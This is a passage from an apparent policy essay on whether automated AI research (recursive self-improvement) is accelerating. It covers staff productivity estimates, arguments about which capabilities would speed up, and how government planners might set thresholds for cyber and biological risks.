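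METR also collected estimates from Anthropic's staff through interviews and informal polls. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a doubling of research effort would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if the new model were no more than 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. But people's impressions of their own productivity are a poor measure of total research effort. The gap between the twelvefold gain in reported productivity and the 1.9-fold gain in progress suggests either that staff overestimate the benefit or that other parts of the process slow them down.

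Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear, and notes that Anthropic redacted part of the report. METR's finding matters for planning even if his forecast is wrong. The official in the cyber example had to order defenses 24 months ahead. At the new pace, a planner with the same lead time would face nearly 46 months' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the defenses arrived.

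### Whether every ability would speed up

Faster AI research does not guarantee faster progress in every capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help developers improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep speeding up its own development. They think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work.

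*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason why gains from automated AI research might not spread to other capabilities. It argues that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence because nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. On this view, an AI system shut in a data center could become excellent at improving benchmark scores without learning how to run a company or a military campaign.

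Reed's claim seems too strong for some of the abilities that worry governments. A developer can generate practice problems in cyber offense inside a data center by building simulated networks and checking whether an attack works. Biology fits his argument better, because a model needs results from real experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. In the invented example at the start of this section, faster AI research might therefore bring the cyber threshold much closer but the biological one only slightly closer. Benchmark scores for different abilities have tended to rise together so far, but that might change if a company concentrated on automating its own research.

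Spillovers are still possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover a training method that lets models learn from far less data, which would help with nearly everything. METR's estimate cannot show whether this has started, since an index built from benchmarks provides little evidence about abilities that are hard to test.

### Specific ability or general intelligence

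Critics of AGI as a planning term can cite automated AI research as support. It is on Toner's list of replacement milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for it in their advice. METR estimated its effect without deciding whether any model was AGI. Officials could also ask companies for the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues request figures on how much each company spends on researchers, experiments and running its own models for research, which would help outsiders estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

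The critics would lose some of this advantage if they called automated AI research by its usual name, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). METR observed in a July note that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require explosive growth or full autonomy. RSI has been under way for years by the loosest definition, but it has not begun by the definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which involves systems fully building their own successors. A June article was titled *RSI Is the New AGI*, and Willison (2026) made the same comparison when OpenAI began using the abbreviation without explaining it.

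Defenders of the AGI concept have a good reply that does not depend on the name. Defense ministries need to track automated AI research because it might affect everything else, and they would not need to if it improved only AI research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how the resulting intelligence could boost both other technologies and the production of ordinary goods if people deployed it throughout the economy. That is close to what many people have in mind when they ask governments to prepare for AGI, and a planner who tracks automated AI research is already planning for general effects.

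The difference affects how an official would set a threshold. For biological uplift, the official can estimate how many additional attacks a given uplift might cause and decide how many are intolerable. A threshold for research acceleration depends on more than one harm. It has to account for how long it takes to patch networks, improve biosecurity and prepare every other response, so the offices responsible for those dangers would have to set it together.

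Restricting one dangerous ability may also do little to slow the research that produces all of them. In the week after OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. The tighter controls may have made Astra safer to work on, but they left the total computing power for those training programs largely unchanged.

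An agency can act on the defenders' point without using their term by sending each new estimate of the pace of AI research to every office that watches a particular danger. It could also repeat its cyber and biology tests whenever the pace rose, to learn how general the effects are. If the models got much better at attacking networks but novices using them did no better in the laboratory, the agency could treat automated research mainly as a warning about cyber offense. If both results improved sharply, it would need to bring forward all its preparations, including those for dangers it had not yet learned to test for.
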